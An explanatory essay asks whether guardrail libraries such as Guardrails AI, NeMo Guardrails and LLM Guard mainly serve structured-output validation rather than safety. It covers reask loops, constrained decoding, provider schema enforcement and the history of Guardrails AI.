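# Are guardrail libraries used mainly to validate structured output?

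## What guardrail libraries are and what the claim says

A guardrail library is a software package that wraps calls to a language model and checks the inputs or outputs against rules the developer chooses. A rule might forbid insults, block credit-card numbers, or require dates to be in a valid format. Vendors mostly present these packages as safety tools, and so does some research. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024) defines guardrails as algorithms that monitor a model's inputs and outputs, and its first example is stopping harmful requests.

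Checking that a date is formatted correctly usually has little to do with preventing harm. It gets clean data into a program. A sceptic can suspect that most developers want guardrail libraries for this purpose, and that the number of people who install them is therefore weak evidence of whether safety research has reached working programmers. This suspicion seems plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

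### Why programs break on a model's text

A language-model application is software that sends text to a model and then uses the reply. If it only shows the reply to a person, the format hardly matters, because someone who expected "2" will understand "about two hours". But code that looks up a field called `answer` stops with an error if the field is missing, and code that adds up hours stops if one of them is a word. Databases and other companies' interfaces also need data in exact formats. JSON Schema, a project that maintains a language for describing data, gives the examples of online shops that need product catalogues in a precise format and health systems that need records in a medical-data standard.

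Models don't reliably supply this strictness on their own. *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial chapter that the model company Cohere wrote with the team behind the Guardrails AI library, describes model output as probabilistic, so the same prompt may not produce the same reply twice. The forum thread *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer* shows developers having this problem with Google's Gemini models in October 2025. One developer asked for a ten-word story about a magic backpack in a field named `answer`. Google's own interface returned it that way, but a second interface, which imitates OpenAI's, returned a list with one entry, whose field was named `story`. This caused trouble for the developer's applications, which expected `answer`. Another developer in the thread found that the fault was intermittent.

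The text in that thread was JSON, a notation that puts named fields and their values inside braces. A schema formally describes the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. The backpack reply was valid JSON but broke its schema. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its schema-enforcement feature, names two typical errors of this kind, leaving out a required field and inventing a value where the schema allows only a fixed list. Text can also fail before it is checked against a schema, because it isn't valid JSON. In the example in Guardrails AI's *Valid JSON*, a stray comma before the closing brace makes the text invalid.

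Python programmers often write schemas with Pydantic, a library in which a schema is a short class that gives each field's name and type on its own line. The Guardrails AI documentation has a toy example, a `Pet` class with text fields for the species and name. Pydantic checks data against the class and reports any field that fails and why.

Structured-output validation checks an output against a schema and rejects, repairs or regenerates it when it doesn't fit. A content-safety check looks for harmful, private or adversarial content in text of any format. Guardrails AI uses the word "validator" for a packaged check of either kind, such as *Valid JSON* or *Toxic Language*. *Toxic Language* runs the text through a pre-trained classifier with seven labels, including "threat" and "insult", and fails the text if the classifier's confidence in any label exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default).

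### The libraries

Guardrails AI is a Python framework from a company of the same name. The company's *What is Guardrails?* lists two functions for the framework: detecting specific types of risk in inputs and outputs, and helping to generate structured data.

NeMo Guardrails, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a toolkit for chatbots and other conversational applications. Its "rails" can stop a bot from discussing politics, keep it on a set dialogue path or extract structured data. It also has defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and against prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads. NVIDIA's comparison of the alternatives lists Guardrails AI under "parsing the output". That is roughly the sceptic's view of Guardrails AI, though NVIDIA is a competitor.

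LLM Guard, by the security company Protect AI, is the library in the group most clearly focused on safety. Protect AI's *LLM Guard* describes it as a security toolkit that sanitises text, detects harmful language and guards against data leaks and prompt injection. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* counts 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs. One of the output scanners, described in Protect AI's *JSON Scanner*, finds JSON in the output, validates it and returns a repaired version if it can. LLM Guard no longer gets updates. Its last release came out in May 2025. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the competing vendor Grepture, says the project's code became read-only on July 9, 2026.

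Instructor's makers describe it as a Python library for extracting structured data from text, images and documents, and don't market it as a safety tool. The developer supplies a Pydantic class, and Instructor sends the schema to the model, validates the response and returns a Python object. If validation fails, Instructor can send the error back to the model and ask again.

Instructor technically fits the definition of a guardrail library, since it wraps model calls and checks outputs against the developer's rules. It can also check content safety. An example in its documentation gives a validator the rule "don't say objectionable things" and uses a language model to judge the output. But counting Instructor as a guardrail library would skew almost any tally towards format and make the sceptic right more or less by definition. The fairer test counts only packages marketed as guardrails and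 uses Instructor for comparison, as an example of a format tool that isn't marketed for safety.

### Two bad replies from one support bot

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service bot. For each complaint, the model has to produce a ticket for the shop's software and a message for the customer. Instructor's documentation has a ready-made ticket schema. The title must have between 5 and 100 characters. The priority must be low, medium, high or critical. The estimated hours, if there are any, must be above 0 and no more than 100, in steps of half an hour. Add one text field, `reply`, for the message, and the model might produce this:

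```
{
  "title": "Refund for a late parcel",
  "priority": "medium",
  "estimated_hours": 0.5,
  "reply": "You are a stupid idiot who can't do anything right."
}
```

This output passes the schema because every field is present, every type is correct, and the priority is on the list. Guardrails AI uses the same insult as an example of text that fails its *Toxic Language* validator, so a developer who had attached that validator to `reply` would have caught it, while the schema alone would have let it reach the customer.

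The model could also get things wrong the other way round:

```
{
  "title": "Refund for a late parcel",
  "priority": "urgent",
  "estimated_hours": "half an hour",
  "reply": "Sorry about the delay. Your refund is on its way."
}
```

A toxicity check would let this message through, but the output fails the schema twice because "urgent" isn't on the list of priorities and "half an hour" isn't a number. Without validation, the ticket software would receive a priority it doesn't support and a duration it can't include in totals.

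Safe outputs do sometimes fail a schema. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal is the safe output, but OpenAI warns that it may not follow the developer's schema. (OpenAI's interface returns refusals in a separate field so that programs can detect them.) Some bad outputs pass both safety and schema checks, such as a polite, correctly formatted promise of a refund that the shop doesn't owe. OpenAI tells developers that outputs produced with its schema feature can still contain mistakes.

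### Four claims in one

A developer can run either check, or both, from the same installed package. Knowing that a company has adopted Guardrails AI therefore doesn't reveal which of the two bad replies it was worried about. The sceptic's claim comes apart into four:

1. The origin claim: guardrail libraries began as format tools.
2. The contents claim: most of the checks they offer concern format.
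3. The use claim: most of their users use them for format.
4. The inference claim: adoption of the libraries therefore says little about the spread of safety research.

None of these implies the next. A library that began with schemas could have added dozens of toxicity and privacy checks since. A library could offer many safety checks that go mostly unused while everybody runs the same JSON validator. And if a library has enough users, even a small minority running safety checks could be a lot of developers.

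The claim that guardrail libraries began as format tools should be checked against the oldest material, such as the first versions of project documents, launch announcements and early papers. It holds if those sources lead with schemas and parsing and describe little or no protection against harm, but fails if the libraries addressed harmful topics or attacks from the start. Current home pages can't settle this because companies rewrite them. The answer could also differ between libraries, in which case the claim would be too broad even if it were true of the best-known one.

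The contents claim holds if more than half of the validators check format, so testing it requires a count. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 validators and eight risk categories, one of which is "Formatting". The catalogue's labels need checking first, because the page for Guardrails AI's *Bert Toxic Language Validator* gives its type as "Format" even though it looks for toxic language. Some validators also don't fit well under either "format" or "safety". Competitor Check flags mentions of rival companies, and Reading Level works out the US school grade a text is suited to. Forcing these into one of the two groups could decide the result, so a third category seems unavoidable to me.

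Testing the use claim requires evidence of which checks developers switch on. Download counts from package registries show only that someone downloaded a package. Public source code is better evidence because it shows which validators a project loads, and researchers can also survey developers. NVIDIA collects data that is close to ideal. Unless the developer opts out, NeMo Guardrails reports which categories of rail are active and which built-in features are on, such as jailbreak detection or content safety, and NVIDIA promises to share adoption trends. However, NVIDIA receives only a count of the flows that developers write themselves, so it can't tell whether any of them check format, and the data covers only one library.

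"Use them for format" is ambiguous when a project runs both a JSON check and a toxicity check. On a strict reading, a project counts for the sceptic only if it runs format checks and no content-safety checks. The use claim would then hold if most projects fit that description, and fail if most run at least one content-safety check. On a looser reading, format only has to be the main reason for installing the library. A survey might show that, but source code can't. The same evidence could easily support the claim on the looser reading but not on the strict one.

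The inference claim depends on where each check came from as well as how widely it is used, because research transfer is the practical use of a method or finding that came from research, here safety research. The hub's Ban List looks for forbidden words by approximate matching, which a developer could use without drawing on safety research. Its Llama Guard validator relies on a classifier that Meta built to sort prompts and replies into safety categories, so it is a much better candidate for transfer. The inference claim holds if content-safety checks are rare in practice, or if the common ones are mostly word lists. In the second case, the sceptic could be wrong about how the libraries are used and still right about research transfer. The claim fails if many developers run checks that came out of safety research. It would also weaken if format checks themselves turned out to prevent harm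 and to draw on that research.

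## How output validation and repair work

Guardrails AI, Instructor and similar libraries put a loop around each model call. The library adds the schema to the prompt, parses the model's answer from text into named fields, and checks each field's type and any other rules the developer set. If a check fails, the library takes whatever action the developer chose for that case. One option is to reask, which means sending the failed output and its error back to the model with a request to correct it. The library then runs the same checks on the new answer.

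### The bank-run example

The README of Guardrails AI, the introductory document on the project's code page, had a small worked example in March 2023. A blog post from March 15 of that year, Symmetrical Data Security's *ShreyaR/guardrails* (2023), reproduces it. The developer wants a model to explain in a tweet what a bank run is and to supply a link for further reading, so the specification has two fields:

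- `explanation` must have between 200 and 280 characters. If it doesn't, the library reasks.
- `follow_up_url` must be a link that the library can reach. If it can't, the library filters the link out.

Guardrails AI adds this specification to the prompt below the question, with an instruction to return only JSON that conforms to it. Nothing enforces the schema at this stage, so the model can still reply with a chatty paragraph or a sixty-character explanation.

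In the README's run, an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 produced an explanation of 207 characters and a link to Investopedia, and both passed. The README prints only the validated output, so there's no way to tell whether the model needed a second attempt. To see the loop do some work, suppose the model had first answered like this:

```
{
  "bank_run": {
    "explanation": "A bank run is when many customers withdraw their money at once.",
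    "follow_up_url": "https://example.com/bank-runs"
  }
}
```

The text parses as JSON, and both fields are present and contain text, so the structure is fine. But the explanation is too short, at 63 characters, so the library sends it back to the model with the error, and the model tries again. If the link is also dead, the library drops it and keeps the rest, and the code that displays the tweet has to handle a missing link.

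The link rule checks slightly more than format. A made-up address can be well formed, so the library has to try the link to detect that it's dead. A working link to an irrelevant page would still pass.

Reask and filter are two of the seven failure actions in Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*, a guide to the library's specification language. Each would treat the 63-character explanation differently:

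| Action | What happens to the short explanation |
|---|---|
| `reask` | The model gets the error and writes a new explanation. |
| `fix` | The library changes the text by a fixed rule, without the model. |
| `filter` | The library removes the explanation and returns the link. |
| `refrain` | The library returns nothing at all, not even the link. |
| `noop` | The short explanation goes through, and the library logs the failure. |
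| `exception` | The program gets an error, which it has to handle or stop. |
| `fix_reask` | The library tries a fix, checks again, and reasks if the text still fails. |

A fix works best when the right correction is mechanical. In an example from Guardrails AI, a field must have two words, so the fix keeps the first two and drops the rest. This always satisfies the rule, but it could easily ruin the meaning. An explanation that is too short is harder to fix this way, because no simple rule can supply the missing content.

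The `noop` action makes it harder to measure use from source code, because a project could load a toxicity validator, set it to `noop`, and record insults while still letting them reach the customer. Also, if a developer names a rule in the specification that Guardrails AI doesn't support, the library by default raises no error and runs no quality checks on that field. A misspelled rule could therefore leave a field unchecked without anyone noticing, unless the developer turns on strict mode.

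### What the model sees on a reask

The Cohere tutorial on Guardrails AI shows a reask in full. The model has to turn a doctor's note into JSON. The note describes a 49-year-old man with a rash on his "face & hair", and the schema allows only Head, Face, Neck or Chest as the affected area. The model first answered "Face & Head", which isn't one of the four allowed values.

Guardrails AI then generated a second prompt. It contained the failed JSON, with an error message next to the bad value that listed the permitted choices. The rest of the prompt was a request to correct the incorrect values, the schema again, and an instruction to enter `null` when unsure. The model returned "Face", and the output passed validation.

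The repaired output fits the schema, but it's arguably a worse description of the patient than the rejected one, since the rash also affected his scalp or beard. The second prompt, as Cohere prints it, omits the doctor's note, so the model had to choose between "Face" and "Head" without the text it was supposed to be summarising. The fault was in the schema, which should have allowed a list of areas, and reasking the model couldn't fix that.

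### How much retries help

Suppose that 8% of answers fail validation and that the developer allows two retries, so the model gets up to three attempts. The 8% is only an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. If each attempt fails independently of the others, the share of requests that still have no valid answer at the end is

0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.08³ = 0.000512, or about 0.05%.

The average number of calls is also easy to work out. Every request needs a first call, 8% need a second, and 0.64% need a third:

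1 + 0.08 + 0.0064 = 1.0864, or about 1.09.

For 100,000 requests, this means 108,640 calls and about 51 requests left without a valid answer. That looks like a great bargain, since 9% more calls have removed more than 99% of the failures. (The extra cost can exceed 9%, because a reask prompt may be longer than the original one.)

Failures probably aren't independent, though. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that caused one failure is more likely to cause another. The doctor's note was hard because the honest answer to the question didn't fit the schema. Other hard inputs might include long documents and documents that lack information the schema requires.

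Suppose instead that 95% of inputs are easy and fail 4% of the time, while the other 5% are hard and fail 84% of the time. The average failure rate on the first attempt is still 8%:

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.08.

But the share left over after two retries is now

0.95 × 0.04³ + 0.05 × 0.84³ ≈ 0.0297, or about 3%.

This is 58 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of the remaining failures come from hard inputs that use up their retries. The average number of calls rises only slightly, to about 1.12, so a developer who watches costs might not notice. In the extreme case, where 8% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, retries fix none of the failures.

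Any spread between easy and hard inputs makes the leftover share larger than the simple calculation suggests, because for a given average failure rate, the average of the cubes is smallest when every input has the same rate. The calculation also leaves out that a reask includes a description of what went wrong, which could make the second attempt better than the first and reduce the leftover share.

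### Constrained decoding

Retries repair an output after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding prevents invalid output as the model writes. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema at that step.

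Take the support ticket whose priority must be low, medium, high or critical. The model has already written `"priority": "` and is about to choose the value. Assume for simplicity that each word is a single token and that the model assigns these made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| urgent | 50% | 0% |
| high | 30% | 60% |
| medium | 15% | 30% |
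| low | 3% | 6% |
| critical | 2% | 4% |

If a schema doesn't allow the word "urgent" but the model would write it half the time, half of the unconstrained outputs would fail validation. Constrained decoding prevents this by setting the probability of "urgent" to zero and scaling up the probabilities of the permitted words so that they add up to 100%. Those words had 50% between them, so each one's probability doubles.

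*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of software, gives the procedure as a short algorithm. The software updates its record of the output's position in the schema and uses it to compute a mask, which marks each token as permitted or blocked. It then applies the mask to the model's scores, picks a token and adds it to the output, repeating these steps until it picks the token that ends the text.

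The mask has to change as the output grows. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) uses the example of a schema for an object with one numeric field, `value`. An opening brace is valid at the start, but once the model has written `{"val`, the only valid tokens are those that continue the field's name.

OpenAI keeps track of this by converting the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid text out of parts that can contain other parts. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and so generally can't handle structures that nest to any depth. Both methods can handle the simple `value` schema, but a web page built from boxes that can hold other boxes to any depth needs the grammar.

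Constrained decoding requires access to the token probabilities during generation. A provider that runs the model has this access, and so does a developer who runs an open model with a tool such as Guidance or Outlines. A library that calls somebody else's model over the internet usually gets only finished text, so it can do little more than check the text and ask the model again. Academic work on constrained decoding dates to at least 2019, well before any of the large providers offered it.

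The method also has drawbacks. In 2024, OpenAI expected the first request with a typical schema to take up to 10 seconds longer while its system prepared the grammar, and up to a minute with a complex one. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that failures become rarer but "more catastrophic", since a confused model can get stuck producing valid output forever. He gave this as one reason developers have to turn on strict enforcement themselves.

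### When the providers took over the schema

In native structured output, the model provider enforces the schema through its own interface, without an added library. None of the three providers below offered it when the Guardrails AI README appeared in March 2023.

OpenAI came part of the way later in 2023 with JSON mode, which makes the model return valid JSON but doesn't hold it to any particular schema. Google followed with a JSON mode for Gemini on April 9, 2024, which Konzelmann and Li (2024) announced. Schema enforcement then arrived on these dates:

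- **Google:** Developers could supply a schema in the Gemini interface from May 30, 2024, according to Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash GA, 1.5 Flash tuning support*. On September 3, Google extended its "controlled generation" from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the cheaper 1.5 Flash and added fixed lists of values, as Liu and Koo (2024), in *Mastering Controlled Generation with Gemini 1.5*, describe.
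- **OpenAI:** Structured Outputs launched on August 6, 2024. OpenAI had also trained its new model to follow complicated schemas, but this alone reached only 93% on the company's benchmark, so it added constrained decoding.
- **Anthropic:** The maker of the Claude models was much later. Its release notes, Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, date the public beta to November 14, 2025 and general availability to January 29, 2026.

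Someone building on Claude therefore had no native schema enforcement for 32 months after the README, and a library with a reask loop was an obvious way to get reliable JSON. When OpenAI launched its own schema enforcement, it acknowledged that developers had been relying on open-source tools, careful prompts and repeated requests. Anthropic promised fewer retries and simpler code in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Both companies clearly intended native enforcement to do what the reask loop had been doing.

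A developer who installed a guardrail library in 2023 may well have wanted valid JSON and had few other ways to get it. Installing one in 2026 is weaker evidence of that purpose.

### Which checks remain

With native structured output, parsing almost always succeeds, and there is much less need to check for missing fields, wrong types and values outside a fixed list. The prompt may still describe the schema, but the provider can supply that description. Anthropic's system, for example, adds its own instructions about the expected format.

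Value rules are a patchwork. Instructor's ticket schema has several, and the providers' current guides differ on which of them they can enforce. "No" in this table means that the provider rules the constraint out or leaves it off its list of supported ones:

| Rule for the ticket | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields are present and have the right type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
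| Priority is one of four values | Yes | Yes, apart from capital letters | Yes |
| Hours are no more than 100 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hours come in steps of 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Title has 5 to 100 characters | No | No | No |

The set of rules that providers enforce changes over time. Google announced support for minimum and maximum values only in November 2025, in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. OpenAI now supports number ranges on its standard models but not on fine-tuned ones (models that a customer has trained further). Geng and colleagues concluded that providers seem to prefer a small set of rules they can enforce reliably, because OpenAI's and Google's systems handled fewer schemas than the open tools but rarely produced output that violated the ones they accepted.

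Anthropic's workaround brings back part of the loop. According to Anthropic, most of its software helpers remove schema rules that the grammar can't enforce, such as a minimum of 100, and add them to the field's description as hints to the model. Helpers that validate responses then check the answer against the original schema. Guardrails AI handled the length of the bank-run tweet in a similar way, by stating the requirement in words and checking the result afterwards.

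Rules that connect several fields are even harder to express in a schema. One example in Anthropic's guide extracts data from an invoice for two widgets at $150 each and a $200 setup fee, totaling $500. The schema requires the total to be a number, so it would also accept $5,000. JSON Schema can't require the total to equal the sum of the line items, but a few lines of Python in a validator can check this.

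An invoice may add up correctly and still contain the wrong prices. Google tells developers to always validate values in their own applications, and to prepare for outputs that fit the schema but are wrong in meaning. Enforcing the schema can hide this kind of error. Liu and Koo warn that if the prompt lacks the information for a required field, the model may fill the field from its training data. Without enforcement, the model might have left the field out, and a validator would have caught the gap. The suggested remedy is to let the field be empty.

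OpenAI and Anthropic warn that a model may refuse a request, and that an answer cut off by the length limit may not match the schema. A program still has to detect both cases.

Instructor's documentation still shows the whole validation and repair loop with current models. Its ticket example allows up to three retries, and a short Python function enforces the half-hour rule by raising the error "Hours must be in 0.5 increments". Because the rule exists only in Python, a provider that receives the schema can't enforce it unless the developer also writes it into the schema.

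### Toxic language in the same loop

Suppose the bank-run developer worries that the model might insult the reader. In Guardrails AI, the developer can attach a toxicity validator to `explanation` in the same place as the length rule and choose from the same failure actions. The library doesn't need a separate safety system for this because each rule is a class that checks whether a value passes, and the rest of the loop works the same way whether that class counts characters or runs a classifier.

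The documentation also treats the two kinds of rule alike. Guardrails AI lists bias-free text and bug-free code together as examples of quality criteria. Cohere's single list of reasons to validate an output includes ensuring that JSON has the right structure, that text contains no profanity or personal data, and that moves in a chess game are legal.

Instructor uses Pydantic to check both the structure and the content of a model's output. For example, when its check for objectionable content rejects the answer that the meaning of life is "to be evil and steal", the program receives a `ValidationError`, the same type of error Pydantic raises for a missing field. Instructor can send either error back to the model so it can try again.

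Some checks are more reliable than others, though. Software can determine with certainty whether a field is missing or a text has 280 characters, but a toxicity classifier makes mistakes, and retries can't correct an insult it misses. Suppose that 8% of replies are insulting, and that the classifier catches 90% of those and never flags a harmless one. On the first attempt, 7.2% of replies go back for a retry and 0.8% are insults that reach customers. Retries add a few more undetected insults, so with two retries about 0.86% of customers get one. By comparison, under the same assumption of independence, the loop left only 0.05% of requests without a valid format.

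Native structured output doesn't catch the support bot's insult either, because the insult fit the schema. A developer who used Guardrails AI to check both JSON and toxicity could leave most of the JSON checking to the model provider, but would still need the toxicity validator.

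## What the projects said they were for

Guardrails AI runs a length check and a toxicity check through the same loop, so the software's design doesn't show which kind of check its makers had in mind. Their own statements are better evidence. Project documents and interviews can show what the makers intended, and press releases can show how they wanted to sell the software, but none of these can establish what developers did with it.

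The statements from spring 2023 are the best evidence on the origin claim, because Guardrails AI hadn't yet launched as a company and had little to sell. It was the project of Shreya Rajpal, an engineer who had recently left the start-up Predibase to work on the library full time. She had earlier worked on self-driving cars at Drive.ai and on autonomous systems at Apple.

### A credit card agreement

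Rajpal built the library to solve a problem of her own. In Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, a podcast interview from May 2023, she describes building applications on language models at the end of 2022. They worked much of the time but often failed, and she could adjust only the prompt. Putting instructions in capitals and adding exclamation marks helped only to a point. She wanted a tool that let a developer specify what a good output looks like and then enforce it.

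Her favourite test case was her own Chase credit card agreement, as she explains in *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails with Shreya Rajpal*, another podcast interview from about the same time, on The Cognitive Revolution. The model had to extract the key terms as JSON. An interest rate had to be a number in a reasonable range, perhaps with a percentage sign, and the name of a fee had to be concise. A toxicity check was irrelevant to this task, but the results had to have the same form every time because other software would use them.

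Rajpal told Latent Space that HTML, the language of web pages, and Pydantic were probably her two biggest inspirations. In HTML, a programmer can give a button code that runs when somebody clicks it. Rajpal similarly gave fields instructions that run when a check fails, so in the bank-run example a bad explanation triggers a reask while a bad link disappears. She took her approach to validation from Pydantic. Both tools come from ordinary application programming and have little to do with AI safety research.

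Rajpal also had a precedent from self-driving cars, where a neural network interprets the surroundings and passes its output to a rule-based decision system. The car has to handle the network's errors. A language model that feeds a database creates a similar problem, and she wanted similar protection between the model and the database.

The README from March 15, 2023, which Symmetrical Data Security copied, fits this account. It offers "structure, type and quality guarantees" and breaks them down into Pydantic-style validation, corrective actions such as reasking, and enforcement of structure and type, with JSON as the example. It doesn't use the word "safety". An undated copy from Guardrails AI, which seems slightly later, has a ten-item roadmap that includes better logging, support for more model providers and a code editor extension. One item is to expand the range of validators, but none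 mentions toxicity, privacy or attacks.

Early users apparently wanted the same thing as Rajpal. When one of the Latent Space hosts asked which of the library's guarantees were surprisingly popular, she named structure and type. She called them the library's core proposition and the first problem people were solving. Her answer is the closest thing to evidence of use in the early material, and it favours the sceptic. Users were contacting Rajpal directly, so few people were better placed to know, and her answer is decent evidence about spring 2023 even though she gave no numbers. It is poor evidence about anything later, because she was speaking a year before any large provider enforced schemas, when people who needed reliable JSON had few other options.

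### Private tables and faithful summaries

Even so, Rajpal never presented the library as purely a format tool. The March README already mentioned bias-free text as a possible requirement, and the later copy moved bias checks up to the first bullet point. By mid-May, the documentation listed about 20 validators. The Latent Space host read out several of them, including checks for profanity, bug-free Python code, and summaries that match their source.

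Rajpal had released a new check for faithful summaries on the morning of that interview. She told The Cognitive Revolution that, for each sentence in a summary, the library finds the most similar passage in the source and scores the similarity. It can then remove any sentence that scores below a threshold the developer sets. If a summary of a bank's annual report included an invented lawsuit, the library would probably remove that sentence, because nothing in the report would resemble it. An invented profit figure could be harder to catch, because the sentence around it might closely match a real one.

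Another of her examples was a tool that turns questions in English into database queries. The library builds a separate test environment with the same structure as the developer's database, runs each query there, and sends any error back to the model. The developer can also forbid queries that delete or change data, and can keep private tables out of the results. These limits go beyond format, because a query that deletes every customer record may be well formed. They prevent harm, although they have little in common with a toxicity classifier.

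Rajpal says the checks test for "correctness", and she leaves it to the developer to decide what counts as correct. She told Latent Space that guardrails would help keep AI agents safe and also simply get them to follow the developer's wishes. She mentioned a developer of a content-creation tool who wanted authentic writing but found the usual models too cleaned up, because their makers had already given them guardrails of a kind.

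The origin claim is therefore roughly right for Guardrails AI. Rajpal's prototype extracted JSON, her README led with structure and type, and her users mostly seem to have wanted the same. But her broader aim was to give developers control over a model's output, and format was the first and most popular kind of control. Within about two months of the March README, she was also promoting checks for profanity, invented content and access to private data.

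### The firewall

Rajpal's description of the library changed faster than the library itself. *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.2.0* (Rajpal, 2023), published on September 7, 2023, described the library as putting a "firewall-like bounding box" around an application. A firewall is a security device that blocks unwanted network traffic, so this description was very different from the earlier one about credit card terms. But the release's first big feature was support for Pydantic, and the sample code defined a movie with a name, a release year and a director whose name had to have two words.

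Two other features in that release were more useful for checking content. One made it easier to guard plain text, such as a chatbot's replies, without defining any fields. The other was a provenance check, in which a second model judges an output against documents the developer supplies.

In *Trust, but Verify*, a conference talk from the same year, Rajpal (2023) went further and called the library a "safety firewall". Her list of common problems still included incorrect structure, alongside hallucination and prompt injection. But the checks she suggested for an application were for personal data, profanity, mentions of competitors, code that doesn't run and summaries that the source doesn't support. Her example of a competitor check was a McDonald's chatbot that shouldn't call Burger King's burger the best in town. The credit card project seems to remain only as a passing example, a rule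 that an interest rate should end in a percentage sign.

The main example in the talk was a help-desk bot. A customer asks how to change a password, and the model invents a location for the setting. The provenance check finds the unsupported part, and the library sends the answer back to the model with an explanation. This reask prompt includes the source material again, unlike the one in Cohere's doctor's note example, so the model can use it to correct the answer. In Rajpal's toy example, the second answer passes.

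For this bot, Rajpal defined a correct response as one with no hallucinations, no foul language and no mention of competitors. She had also talked about correctness in the spring, but two of these three requirements had more to do with the company's reputation than with accuracy. TWIML AI's *Ensuring LLM Safety for Production Applications with Shreya Rajpal*, the summary of another podcast interview, uses "safety" just as loosely. It gives most of its attention to kinds of hallucination, though a hallucination that keeps a customer from finding the password setting is annoying but hardly dangerous.

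### The company launch

Guardrails AI formally launched as a company on February 15, 2024, with $7.5 million in seed funding. In the press release, TMCnet's *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), the company calls itself an "AI assurance company" and its product a "reliability layer" and a "safety layer". Its example rules are that a health insurer's bot must never give medical advice, a lawyer's tool must never cite made-up cases, and a support bot must not recommend a competitor. A technical adviser at the brokerage Robinhood, one of the company's customers, provided a statement about putting safety first. By this point, someone who read only the press release could easily have missed that the library produced JSON.

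The company also launched Guardrails Hub that day, as a place to find and share validators. Rajpal's announcement, Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), discusses bias, medical diagnoses and financial regulation, but the first validator in its installation instructions checks text against a pattern. The sample code requires a name to start with a capital letter, so "Sarah" passes and "john" fails. Toxicity and competitor checks come next, under a heading about safety.

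A later version of the README for Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai/guardrails*, with a news item from February 2025, shows the same contrast. It lists the library's two functions as detecting risks and then generating structured data, which reverses the emphasis of March 2023. But the first example is again a pattern check, this time for phone numbers. The second checks "Shut the hell up! Apple just released a new iPhone." for toxicity and mentions of competitors, and flags the first sentence as toxic and Apple as a competitor.

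A pattern check is a convenient first example because it is short and needs no machine-learning model, so the choice is only weak evidence of what the library is for. Still, new users who followed the instructions in order in either 2024 or 2025 would have started with a format check, and some may have stopped there.

The news item was about a benchmark. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 products in six "safety domains":

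- jailbreak prevention
- detection of personal data
- content moderation
- hallucination detection
- competitor presence
- restricted topics

None of the six is about format. This looks like the end point of the shift from structure to safety, but it may also be because a benchmark is useful for comparing detectors that make mistakes, and a JSON check makes hardly any. The list also stretches the meaning of safety. Guardrails AI describes the competitor domain as preventing unauthorised use of proprietary data and models, but the competitor check in its README only detects company names, such as Apple. Keeping those names out of a chatbot's answers may help the business, but it protects almost nobody from harm.

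### Why the emphasis changed

Guardrails AI was promoting safety before Google and OpenAI offered schema enforcement, so the dates don't support the idea that it originally turned to safety because model providers had taken over that job and it needed something else to sell. Rajpal was using the firewall comparison in September 2023, and the company launched with its safety language in February 2024. Google didn't let developers supply a schema until May 2024, and OpenAI released Structured Outputs that August.

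Rajpal may have expected this, though. In May 2023, a Latent Space host asked her which parts of her product better models would threaten. She expected longer inputs, lower costs and faster responses, and she had noticed that OpenAI's models were already producing more valid web addresses. But she thought that better models still wouldn't behave the same way every time, that no amount of training data would cover every odd input, and that different applications would keep needing different rules. If she was right, checking a particular business's rules was likely to stay useful longer than checking for valid JSON.

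Customers and investors probably mattered too. A brokerage has obvious reasons to pay for protection against a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, and less reason to pay for correctly formatted JSON, which free libraries could already help with. This is a guess, though, and neither Rajpal nor the company gave it as the reason.

The company kept working on output format. The library's release notes, as copied by Safety CLI, list the addition of constrained decoding for JSON among the work for version 0.5.0. Joseph Catrambone, the engineer who contributed it, also wrote a company blog post about generating structured data with JSON mode. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, dates the post August 7, 2024, the day after OpenAI launched Structured Outputs.

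By the time of the later README, Guardrails AI also relied on model providers for some of the work. If a model supported function calling, which has the model fill in the inputs to a piece of code, the library used that to get structured data. For other models, it put the schema in the prompt, as it had in 2023. The marketing no longer led with format, but the mid-2026 documentation still named structured data as one of the library's two functions, and developers could use the library only to get JSON.

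### Snowglobe

Guardrails AI's *Introducing Snowglobe* (August 14, 2025) presents the company's next product, a tool unrelated to schemas that tests conversational agents with simulated users before release. The company says most teams test an agent on perhaps 50 to 100 hand-picked examples, which cover only the easy cases. Snowglobe creates varied characters who talk to the agent, which is meant to expose hallucinations, off-topic replies and policy violations before customers encounter them.

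Guardrails AI's *Reliable AI Though Simulation Testing Webinar* (2025) attributes the company's decision to build Snowglobe to the three questions it heard most often while building the library and helping customers: which guardrails they needed, how effective these were, and how to know what was working. This is a small piece of evidence about the company's users. Someone who only validates JSON would hardly need to ask these questions, since the output either fits the schema or doesn't. They make much more sense for toxicity or hallucination checks, which can fail without anyone noticing.

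This suggests that a fair number of the people talking to the company were running content checks or considering it. But the company was advertising a webinar about a product that addresses these questions, and developers who were happy validating JSON had little reason to get in touch. The evidence counts slightly against the sceptic's view.

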